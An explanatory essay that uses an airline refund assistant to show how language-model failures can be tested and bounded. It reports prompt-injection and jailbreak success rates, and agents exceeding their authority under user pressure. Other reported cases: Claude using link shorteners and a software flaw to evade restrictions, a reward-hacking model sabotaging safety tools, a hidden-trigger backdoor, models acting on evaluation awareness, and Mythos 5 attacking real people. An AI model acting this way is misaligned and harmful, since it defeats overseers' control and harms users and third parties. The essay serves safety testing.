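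These figures describe products more than single models. When a filter blocks a request to one of the newest models, an older model may answer instead. In the stronger test, every attack on Fable 5.1 that succeeded was answered by an older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none led to a failure. The 3/*n* rule would give a ceiling of 0.1% on its own failure rate, but the requests came from only 40 scenarios, and the filter had already removed many of the most suspicious requests.

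Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained its attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers seldom know their target so well, and repeated attempts may get them caught. The test is still a useful warning to an airline whose assistant has so far faced only the weaker kind of attack.

### More attempts

An attacker can usually try again at almost no cost. If attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success, at least one of *k* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat give results from later Claude models to set beside CAISI's:

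| Test | Success on one try | Number of tries | Success within those tries | If all tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

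Repeated attempts help attackers a great deal, but less than they would if each attempt had an independent chance of success, because every attack fails in some scenarios while in others one soon succeeds. The airline could look for the actions that attackers can get the assistant to take, and remove them. It would have to test with its own tools and documents, because resistance to attack varies with the setting. In a coding test, for example, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts.

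### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models usually fail less often on a given set of attacks. Gray Swan turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and The Decoder reported that the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic later added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to the benchmark results it reports. On this larger set, the success rate was 4.8% against Opus 5, and it rose from 2.8% to 6.5% against Fable 5. Replies from replacement models probably don't explain the increase, because they failed about as rarely on this benchmark as the newer models' own replies. It is more likely that the attacks had improved.

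The figure then fell to 1.0% with Fable 5.1, while most models from other developers scored between 24% and 53%. This is progress against attacks people have already found. It is weaker evidence of how the new model would hold up against attackers who have had time to study it, and Anthropic notes that models usually do worse when a competition has targeted them directly.

Resistance to planted instructions can also improve while resistance to hostile users gets worse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. But in tests of coding and computer use without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

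### How agents fail under pressure

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 simulated tasks in which a second model played a user who pressed the agent to overstep its authority or cut corners. The main automated judge and three others rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe on average. The rate was below 10% for two Claude models and above 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote the tasks to provoke failures, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use. People who checked 160 runs agreed with the main judge 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

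Jia and colleagues then examined 170 unsafe runs step by step and assigned a main cause to each:

- In 48, the agent misjudged what it had the authority to do.
- In 40, it gave in to pressure from the user.
- In 29, it misread the context.
- In 26, it didn't think through the consequences.

The remaining 27 had other causes. In one run, an agent closed a building permit even though the records it had just opened showed a fire inspection was still pending.

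The first unsafe step came within the agent's first two turns in 93 of the 170 runs (55%). This is only weak evidence that failures come early, because no run lasted more than four turns and an even spread would put half of the first unsafe steps in the first two. A separate comparison on 180 tasks gives better evidence, since raising the limit from four turns to ten increased the unsafe share only from 43% to 49%.

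An impatient but honest customer can put much the same pressure on the agent, so some of these failures belong in the part of the airline's sum that covers honest users. In 79 of the 170 runs, the agent exceeded its authority or acted without a required confirmation. Limits enforced in code can stop many failures of that kind, whatever the user's motive.

### What a failed attack proves

Adversarial testing is good at finding failures, but the number of attempts made is a poor guide to how many failures remain. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies from the entries to a competition, but 63 of the remaining successful entries were slight variations by one participant, which worked across 21 scenarios. Successes rose roughly in line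 with attempts throughout the competition. This could mean that new attacks were far from exhausted, or that people kept reusing the ones that worked. For these reasons, and because participants spread their effort unevenly, Dziemian and colleagues advise against reading the success rates as measures of security in real use.

A test can still support a claim about attackers who are no stronger than the testers. With its strongest safeguards on, Anthropic's browser agent running Fable 5.1 withstood ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Attempts in the same scenario are related, so it is safer to count 110 trials than 1,100. That gives a ceiling of about 2.7% on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed. The ceiling applies to those attacks, with ten tries per scenario, in scenarios like the ones chosen. If someone later invents a better attack, the ceiling will still hold for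 the old ones, just as Opus 5's 2.7% still held for the earlier attacker, but the airline will need a ceiling that covers the new attack.

The airline could make such a claim about its own assistant by hiring 30 testers, giving each a week and 200 conversations, and recording whether anyone obtains an undeserved refund. If nobody does, the airline can say with 95% confidence that at most about 10% of similar people would succeed with the same budget. This assumes the testers work separately and resemble the attackers in skill and access. Giving them more information than an outsider would have, as the competition did, makes the claim more cautious.

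But attackers share what they find, so the airline also needs to know the chance that anyone succeeds. If 50 people of that kind attack the assistant in a year and each has a 10% chance, at least one will almost certainly get through. To show that the chance of any of the 50 succeeding is below 5%, the airline would have to show that each person's chance is below about 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 testers without a success. Few companies could hire that many, so most would do better to assume that somebody will get through and set the payment limits low enough that they can afford the losses when the method spreads.

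## Failures that come from knowledge outside the task

Payment limits cap what an attacker can take, but they don't control what the refund assistant writes, and an honest customer can also lead it away from refunds. Suppose a woman whose flight was cancelled asks for her $312 back, then says her insulin is in her checked bag and asks whether she can skip tonight's dose. The assistant can answer the insulin question too, and its answer may be good or bad.

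If one conversation in 5,000 includes a health question, the airline will see 200 a year. These questions, like claims after a passenger's death, are too rare for a random sample of 3,000 to catch reliably. The airline is also less likely to think of writing tests for them than for those claims, because health questions have nothing to do with refunds.

### Why instructions leave the knowledge in place

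A language model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers, called weights. The airline's instructions change how likely each reply is but don't change the weights, so the model still has knowledge unrelated to its job.

An instruction to discuss only refunds therefore works by making a polite refusal the most likely reply to an off-topic question. That may be enough when a user simply asks for a poem. It is less reliable when half the message is about a refund and half is about insulin, because the model has instructions to help with the refund half and receives both halves as one piece of text.

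### Errors on the subject and off it

Some chatbot failures occur within the assigned task. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy allowed no claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what the chatbot told Moffatt and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

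A test based on the task could have caught this mistake. Anyone listing the reasons people ask for a cheaper fare would include bereavement, and comparing the reply with the policy page takes a minute. Outside knowledge can contribute to such errors, since a model that has read many airlines' rules may mix them up. But the tester still knows which requests to test.

Other failures have nothing to do with the chatbot's job. In January 2024 a customer of the delivery company DPD, who couldn't get help with a missing parcel, asked its chatbot for a poem about how bad the company was. It wrote one, and it swore when he asked it to. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. A month earlier, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, got its sales chatbot to write computer code. One visitor also got it to agree to sell him a new Tahoe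 for a dollar, though that request was related to its job.

The line between the two kinds is not always clear. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) mentions a meal planner that gave people toxic recipes when they entered toxic ingredients. The planner was meant to produce recipes, and only the ingredients were unusual.

All four products were in public use, so these cases show that such failures reach customers. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because most of these users were trying to provoke the software and the anecdotes don't include a count of the conversations that went well.

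### Refusals and wrong turns in a car

Tests show in more detail how a habit from general training can appear in a narrow job. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by voice. One program transcribes the driver's words, a language model chooses a command script, and the script operates the vehicle. For each of four models, they spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park.

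When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. Developers train chat models to decline some requests, which is usually safe in a chat window but may be the most dangerous choice in a moving car. The three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, all chose to stop.

Feakins and colleagues also found that models chose the wrong kind of action, such as changing lanes when the driver had asked to change speed. All four models responded to "Please speed up" by moving to the left lane. This is weaker evidence of outside knowledge, because the simple keyword rules that the researchers used for comparison led to the same script. The models' choices matched those of the rules on 57% to 70% of commands, but this doesn't measure accuracy because the rules could be wrong too.

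One refusal in 30 commands is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 17%. That range assumes a random sample, but the researchers picked the commands themselves. They present the experiment as proof that such failures can occur, not as an estimate of how often they do.

Agents with more tools have more ways to use what they know. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts a number of cases into four groups:

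- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web-page tool.

These cases come from evaluations and Anthropic's own use of the model, not from customers' products, although the websites were real and some belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. None of the tasks can have required teaching the model about link shorteners. It already knew about them, and that knowledge became relevant when a tool obstructed its work.

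The refund assistant can't reach a web server, so most of that knowledge is harmless. But suppose the booking system requires the passenger's surname to open a record. A model that knows which surnames are common could try twenty of them. The airline can prevent this with ordinary code that locks the record after three wrong names, but only if someone foresees the problem.

### Narrow training with wide effects

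The airline might prefer to retrain the model on refund conversations. This is called fine-tuning, and it does change the weights, but it can also change behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained a security hole it didn't mention. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI. The researchers then asked the model eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

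A comparison model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the code for a security class. That model did not change in this way, so the code alone was evidently not the cause. One plausible explanation is that the first model learned something general from the deceit in its examples, such as how a malicious adviser behaves, and applied it everywhere.

The paper's experiment with a hidden trigger matters most for testing. The researchers trained another model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Fewer than one in 1,000 of its answers to the general questions were misaligned when the phrase was absent, but it gave hostile answers again when the phrase was included. A tester who didn't know the phrase could have asked thousands of questions and seen almost no misaligned answers.

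The researchers trained these laboratory models on deliberately bad examples. A later case is closer to commercial practice. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. The paper's title attributes this to "reward hacking", which means earning a high score in training by cheating instead of doing the task.

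Polite refund transcripts are very different from secret security holes, and most fine-tuning probably has no such dramatic effect. Still, Feakins and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues in which seemingly harmless training data had unintended consequences. An airline that fine-tunes its model and then reruns only its refund tests would miss these. It should also repeat some general questions, including those about insulin.

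### Teaching a model to refuse everything else

Fine-tuning can also keep a model on its subject. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) called this "scoping" and tried it on three families of models and a wide range of tasks. When they had varied examples of irrelevant requests, the simplest method, training the model on those requests paired with refusals, worked best. When the examples were less varied, Circuit Breakers did quite well. This method trains the model so that its internal activations are disrupted when it begins to produce unwanted material.

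That result brings back part of the problem that scoping was meant to solve, because the best method needs a varied collection of irrelevant requests, and whoever assembles it has to imagine what customers might ask. The airline can at least measure the effect by leaving whole subjects, such as medicine or programming, out of training and checking whether the model refuses requests about them too.

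### A bound on off-subject replies

Emde and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for every possible input, including future attacks. They judge the reply without looking at the message that prompted it. They add a second, much smaller model, called the guide, trained only on text about the permitted subject. For a system limited to Shakespeare's plays, the main model had about two billion parameters, and the guide, trained only on the plays, had 34 million.

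Their method, VALID, works as follows:

1. The main model writes a reply.
2. The software calculates how probable that reply was for the main model, given the customer's message, and how probable it is for the guide, which never sees the message.
3. If the first probability is at most 2^(*kN*) times the second, the customer gets the reply. Here *N* is the reply's length in tokens and *k* is a setting that the operator chooses.
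4. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to *T* times in all, and then the system abstains.

The guarantee follows almost directly. A reply *y* gets through on any one try only if the main model's chance of writing it was no more than 2^(*kN*) × G(*y*), where G(*y*) is the guide's probability for it. With *T* tries,

chance that the customer receives *y* ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *T* × G(*y*).

The customer's message appears nowhere on the right-hand side, so no wording of it can raise the limit.

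The paper gives token probabilities for an illustration. With *k* = 2, one try and replies of ten tokens, they lead to these results:

| Reply | Main model, per token | Guide, per token | Ratio per token (limit 4) | Outcome | Highest chance of this reply for any message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the subject | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | Sent | 1 in 10 million |
| Off the subject | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | Blocked | 1 in 100 trillion |

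Even the limit for the permitted reply is tiny, because any exact sequence of ten tokens is improbable. But that limit is still a thousand times the main model's chance of writing the reply, so it doesn't block the reply. A larger *k* would block fewer good replies but weaken the guarantee.

The bound applies to one exact reply at a time, but the airline wants to know the chance of any off-subject reply. Adding up the bounds for all forbidden ten-token replies gives a limit of about a million times the guide's total chance of writing one of them. To bring that limit below 1 in 1,000, the guide's chance would have to be below about one in a billion. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take about 3 billion samples from the guide, with none off the subject. For 50-token replies the multiplier is 10^30, and no feasible amount of sampling would be enough.

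Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the full sum is intractable, and instead certify the worst case on a finite list of off-subject replies. For a system that handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and an operator who can tolerate one reply from the list per year, they suggest a limit of roughly one in a billion. That limit applies to each reply separately, so the combined chance for a list of 1,000 could be up to a thousand times higher. They report tight limits with little increase in refusals across their three subjects (Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions).

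A certificate of this kind would not have helped Moffatt. "You can claim the reduced fare within 90 days" is normal airline language, so a guide trained on airline conversations would assign it a fairly high probability. The guide has no access to the policy or the booking, so it can't detect a false statement that is on topic, or a refund to the wrong card.

### When the model recognises a test

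In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software designed to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during those tests. A language model can recognise a test without any such code, because its training text includes papers, forum posts and test sets that show how people evaluate language models. The refund job doesn't need this knowledge either.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on the institute's findings, Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

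In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous author cheema (2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to showing whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. Anthropic's investigators examined the internal state of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and in 43% of the transcripts a judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

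The sampling argument assumes that the assistant responds to a message in a test as it would in real use. Suppose it recognises 90% of the airline's 3,000 tests, perhaps because every simulated customer has an unusually tidy booking. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, only the other 300 conversations are evidence about real use, and the ceiling on the failure rate after a run with no failures is 1% instead of 0.1%. Most additional tests from the same simulator would be recognisable too.

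Models can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software that others rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

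In its analysis of recent incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. A belief that nothing is at stake therefore can't explain all such behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

A refund conversation gives a model much less reason to suspect a test than a staged cyberattack does, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use. The airline can give the model even less reason for suspicion by replaying real customers' messages. If a live trial then shows a clearly higher failure rate for the same kinds of request, another possible cause to check is that the model recognised the tests.

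### How general knowledge rescues a narrow system

Removing a model's knowledge of everything except refunds would make it worse at handling refunds. Yunis and colleagues observe that narrow deployments still need general language understanding. A customer may write "nan passed Tuesday so we're not going", use a language the airline never tested, or blame a volcano that erupted that morning. No rule in the software covers such a message, but the assistant may well interpret it correctly.

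McDermid and colleagues connect this to Safety-II, a school of safety engineering which holds that in open, unpredictable settings, safety comes largely from people adapting to events nobody planned for. The assistant's ability to adapt comes from the same general knowledge that lets it write poems about the company.

Suppose 2% of the airline's conversations, or 20,000 a year, contain something its designers didn't foresee. A rigid program would fail in all of them, while an assistant that coped with 95% would succeed in 19,000. But suppose the assistant also gives bad answers to 20 of the airline's 200 health questions. Any one of those answers could do more harm than a thousand wrong refunds. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 60 of the unforeseen ones, so its failure rate would reflect the benefit fairly well, but it would probably include none of the bad medical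 answers.

When a model responds correctly to a garbled request, it can also be hard to tell whether it recovered the meaning or guessed. In the car experiment, the transcription program once turned "I want to leave easily after the event" into a sentence of Welsh, and GPT-5.2 still chose the correct script, which was to exit. But Gemini 3 Flash received only the word "you" in place of a request to wait for an oncoming vehicle, and it also correctly stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 received nothing when the driver asked to slow down and move right, and it moved left. Feakins and colleagues count acting on such badly garbled input as a hazard even when the action is correct. An assistant that asks the customer to repeat herself would be safer, and the airline can test for that by sending it blank and scrambled messages.

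Strict limits on subject matter would also block some replies that everyone would want. If a customer waiting at the gate types that the man beside her has collapsed, the best reply tells her to call for medical help at once. A guide trained only on refund conversations would give that reply a very low probability, so the system might abstain.

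## Whether failures nobody has thought of can be found and bounded

The airline can test how its assistant answers a customer sitting beside a collapsed passenger only after somebody has thought of that situation. Nobody can write a test for an unforeseen failure, or a payment rule to block it. Carmakers have a procedure for such failures in the safety standard ISO 21448, and an older statistical method can estimate how often new kinds of failure will turn up.

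### Hazards without a fault

The standard ISO 26262 deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) deals with vehicles that do something dangerous without such a fault, either because the specification left something out or because a component works as designed but not well enough for the conditions. For example, a working camera may miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The low sun is a triggering condition, a feature of the situation that sets off the hazardous behaviour.

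The refund assistant can fail in the same way. Suppose a customer in Auckland has flights on Monday and Tuesday, and on Wednesday morning she writes that yesterday's flight was cancelled. The airline's software gives the model the date in Los Angeles, where it is still Tuesday, so the model takes "yesterday" to mean Monday. It finds that Monday's flight departed and refuses the refund. The model, the clock and the booking system all worked as designed. The triggering condition is a customer using a word like "yesterday" when her date differs from the software's.

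### Four areas and a loop

The standard sorts scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four areas, which for the airline might contain:

| Area | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Known, not hazardous | A customer with a cancelled flight gives a valid code and receives $312 |
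| 2. Known, hazardous | A customer asks the assistant to send the refund to a different card |
| 3. Unknown, hazardous | The Auckland customer, before anyone at the airline has noticed the problem |
| 4. Unknown, not hazardous | A customer dictates a message in the car, and the assistant ignores the satnav directions mixed into it |

Identifying a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it moves it from area 2 to area 1, as *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe the steps, which they followed for an emergency braking system in a simulator:

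1. Engineers specify what the system should do and list what could go wrong. They accept the risks that are already tolerable.
2. For each remaining risk, they look for triggering conditions.
3. If the system responds badly to one, they change the system and its specification.
4. In verification, they test the known hazardous scenarios.
5. In validation, they search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the system is to meet them in use. Anything they find becomes a known scenario and goes round the loop again.

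The residual risk is the risk that remains at the end, and the company releases the system if it is small enough. For step 3, the standard's options include improving the system, restricting what it does and handing control to a person. The airline could give the model the customer's local date, or have it confirm the flight number before refusing anyone.

Engineers can directly assess each scenario in the known hazardous area. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that engineers must use statistical testing to show that scenarios in the unknown hazardous area pose little risk. The paper also points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not how dangerous they are. For example, one unknown way for a model to reveal a passenger's address could be more dangerous than a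 hundred ways for it to misread a date.

The company largely decides how small the residual risk has to be and how to measure it. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate residual risk but provides no method for working out how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. The paper reviewed 159 papers on generating driving scenarios and concluded that existing techniques didn't meet the standard's requirements. Calculating residual risk requires scenarios that completely represent the real world, which the standard itself treats as infeasible. The review covers work published before 2023, and later techniques may do better, but manufacturers would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

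### Which steps transfer to text

No one appears to have published an application of ISO 21448 to a text agent. Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 papers, all about automated driving, but this is weak evidence because they searched only for such papers. The closest work combines language models with vehicles. Feakins and colleagues built a safety argument for language models in cars, and *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses language-model agents to write difficult scenarios for testing other autonomous systems. The standard covers only road vehicles, so it can be applied to a refund assistant only by analogy.

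Hazard analysis transfers easily to software that contains a language model. Carnegie Mellon University's *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (2024) proposes one established method. The analyst considers how each action the system can perform could cause harm. The assistant might withhold a refund it owes, pay one it doesn't owe, pay before the airline has confirmed the cancellation, or pay the same $312 twice. The method doesn't need a list of possible messages because it starts from the assistant's actions, which are few.

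The standard also covers misuse that a designer can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention while a partly automated car steers. The airline's equivalents would be a customer who pastes in a long email thread or gives the booking code for last year's trip. The standard excludes deliberate abuse and cyberattacks. Planted instructions would be the equivalent of a cyberattack, which a separate vehicle security standard covers. The line between foreseeable misuse and deliberate abuse is harder to draw in a conversation. For example, a customer who exaggerates an illness falls somewhere between the two.

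The third part that carries over is monitoring after release, which a company must plan beforehand. Reichenbächer and colleagues give examples of what a car might record, such as emergency reactions and moments when the driver unexpectedly took over. The airline could record when a customer asks for a human or writes again the next day about the same booking, and the Auckland customer would probably do both. These signals can reveal a failure that nobody has defined, because they show that something went wrong without identifying what.

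Listing the triggering conditions is much harder. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* counts a scenario as a triggering condition if a numerical safety measure falls below zero at any time during the simulation. The airline can measure payment errors by comparing what the assistant paid with what the airline owed, but it has no such measure for misleading advice. The set of conditions to search is also less well defined. Engineers know that glare, rain and darkness impair cameras because they understand how cameras work, but nobody has a comparable account of which phrases a language model will misread.

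Language models can help extend a list of possible failures, but they tend to extend it in directions people have already chosen. For the tests by Jia and colleagues, experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each family of risks, and a model used them to write 100 candidates for each type of risk. The process deliberately kept the new scenarios within the intended type, so it is better suited to finding unfamiliar versions of a known problem than new types of problem.

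Exposure rates are also hard to estimate because, as Reichenbächer and colleagues explain, engineers have to account for any link between being in a scenario and meeting a triggering condition there. Suppose 2% of the airline's customers write from a place where the date differs from the software's, and 5% of all customers use a word like "yesterday". If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in 1,000 conversations a year. But stranded travellers often write the day after a cancellation, and if 30% of the customers whose date differs use such a word, the number is 6,000. Reichenbächer and colleagues want to measure such links with data from customers' cars. The airline could do the same with its conversations, but only after launch.

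### Counting the types that occur once

Validation requires estimating what the tests have missed. Alan Turing worked on this kind of problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and I. J. Good, who had worked with him, published a method for such estimates in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate what share of the insects in a forest belong to species they haven't caught.

Suppose the airline draws a random sample of 3,000 conversations, sorts the failures by type, and finds 12 types that each occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation shows a new type of failure is

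(number of types seen once) / (number of conversations) = 12 / 3,000 = 0.4%.

If we set aside one of the 3,000 conversations at random, the chance that it contains a failure type missing from the other 2,999 is exactly 12 in 3,000, because only the 12 one-off types appear in just one conversation. The 3,001st conversation has almost the same relation to the first 3,000, so its chance of containing a new failure type is about the same.

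If that estimate is right, a year of a million conversations will include about 4,000 failures of types that never appeared in testing. The count of 12 depends partly on chance, so the true share could easily be 0.2% or 0.7%.

The estimate is most useful when the tests have found some failures and the airline wants to know what fixing them will achieve. Suppose the sample contained 40 failures, made up of the 12 one-offs and 28 from a few common types, for an overall failure rate of 1.3%. If the airline fixed every type it had seen and broke nothing else, the rate would fall to about 0.4%. If the sample contained no failures, the formula would give zero, which is too optimistic, so the airline should use the 3/*n* ceiling of 0.1% instead.

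In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought the method to software testing. Böhme studied fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Crashes are rare, so Böhme counted every distinct behaviour, meaning the route an input takes through the code and whether it crashes. A new kind of crash is always a new behaviour, so the chance of a new kind of crash can't be higher than the chance of a new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the method doesn't depend on the programming language or the technique for generating tests.

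A related formula estimates how many types remain unseen:

unseen types ≈ (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice).

Böhme tried both formulas on a program that decodes images:

| Testing time | Inputs | Behaviours seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next input shows a new one | Estimated number still unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 1,427 |
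| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 107 |

The second estimate was too low. The fuzzer had found about 5,100 behaviours after a day, which put the expected total at about 5,200, but by the end of the week it had found 5,392, none of them a crash. The estimated chance of finding a new behaviour is generally more reliable than the estimated total, because a great many very rare behaviours can together occur on only a tiny share of inputs.

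### When the estimate is wrong

Böhme's statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If the airline's simulated customers all live in Los Angeles, the tests will never include a misread date, and the Good-Turing estimate won't include the chance of one. A simulator with a narrow range will soon stop producing new failures, which looks the same as having found nearly all of them.

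The sample must also be random. A fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so one lucky input can suddenly give it access to a new part of the program. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's fuzzer had tested 70.5% of the program's executable statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were within a percentage point. An airline that lets a tester follow up promising failures should expect similar jumps.

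Paraphrases cause a less obvious error. If the airline tests every case in ten wordings, a failure that depends on the case rather than the wording will usually occur several times. Few types of failure will then occur only once, so the estimate will fall towards zero even though the airline has tested no more cases. The airline can avoid this by counting each case once, however many of its wordings fail.

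The biggest difficulty with text is deciding what counts as a type. Böhme's tools identify each route through the code automatically, but a person or a model has to sort failed conversations. One reviewer might sort the 40 failures into four broad types, such as "wrong amount" and "invented rule", each with several members. No type then occurs only once, so the estimate is zero. Another reviewer might treat every failure as its own type, which makes the estimate 1.3%. The airline can make the number more meaningful by setting its sorting rules in advance, for example by counting two failures as one type if the same change would fix both.

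Someone also has to recognise each failure. If the judge marks a polite refusal correct because it matches Monday's flight record, the Auckland mistake is left out of the count entirely, when it should be counted as a type seen once. People who read a few hundred random conversations without a checklist are more likely to notice it.

### School buses after 100 million miles

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo the next month. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the company's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week.

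Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. An update released in August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing. This is a hazard without a fault in the standard's sense, because keeping clear of buses is usually good behaviour.

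The problem was less rare than the 100 million miles suggest. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August software. If so, the earlier miles could not have revealed it, though NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo deployed the update widely in mid-September, and its field monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. The company knew of 12 citations over the seven weeks from September 25, or about one for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, testers driving the new release at random would have needed about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing a violation. A simulated test in which the bus stayed stopped for long enough might have found the problem within hours.

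Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to fix the problem by November 17, and the incidents had caused no collisions. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the fix, and that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate.

At least one later incident involved human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes a taxi in Austin that stopped correctly for a school bus on January 12. The taxi then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the taxi drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The airline could have the same problem if it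 fixed the Auckland mistake by having the assistant ask staff which flight the customer meant, because a hurried employee might also choose Monday.

### A power cut and a queue

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

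Dark traffic lights were a known scenario. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat them as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes robotaxis losing contact with remote staff as the larger danger.

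A single car tested at one dark traffic signal would have passed. Many cars needing help at the same time triggered the failure, and a test of one car can't reproduce that condition.

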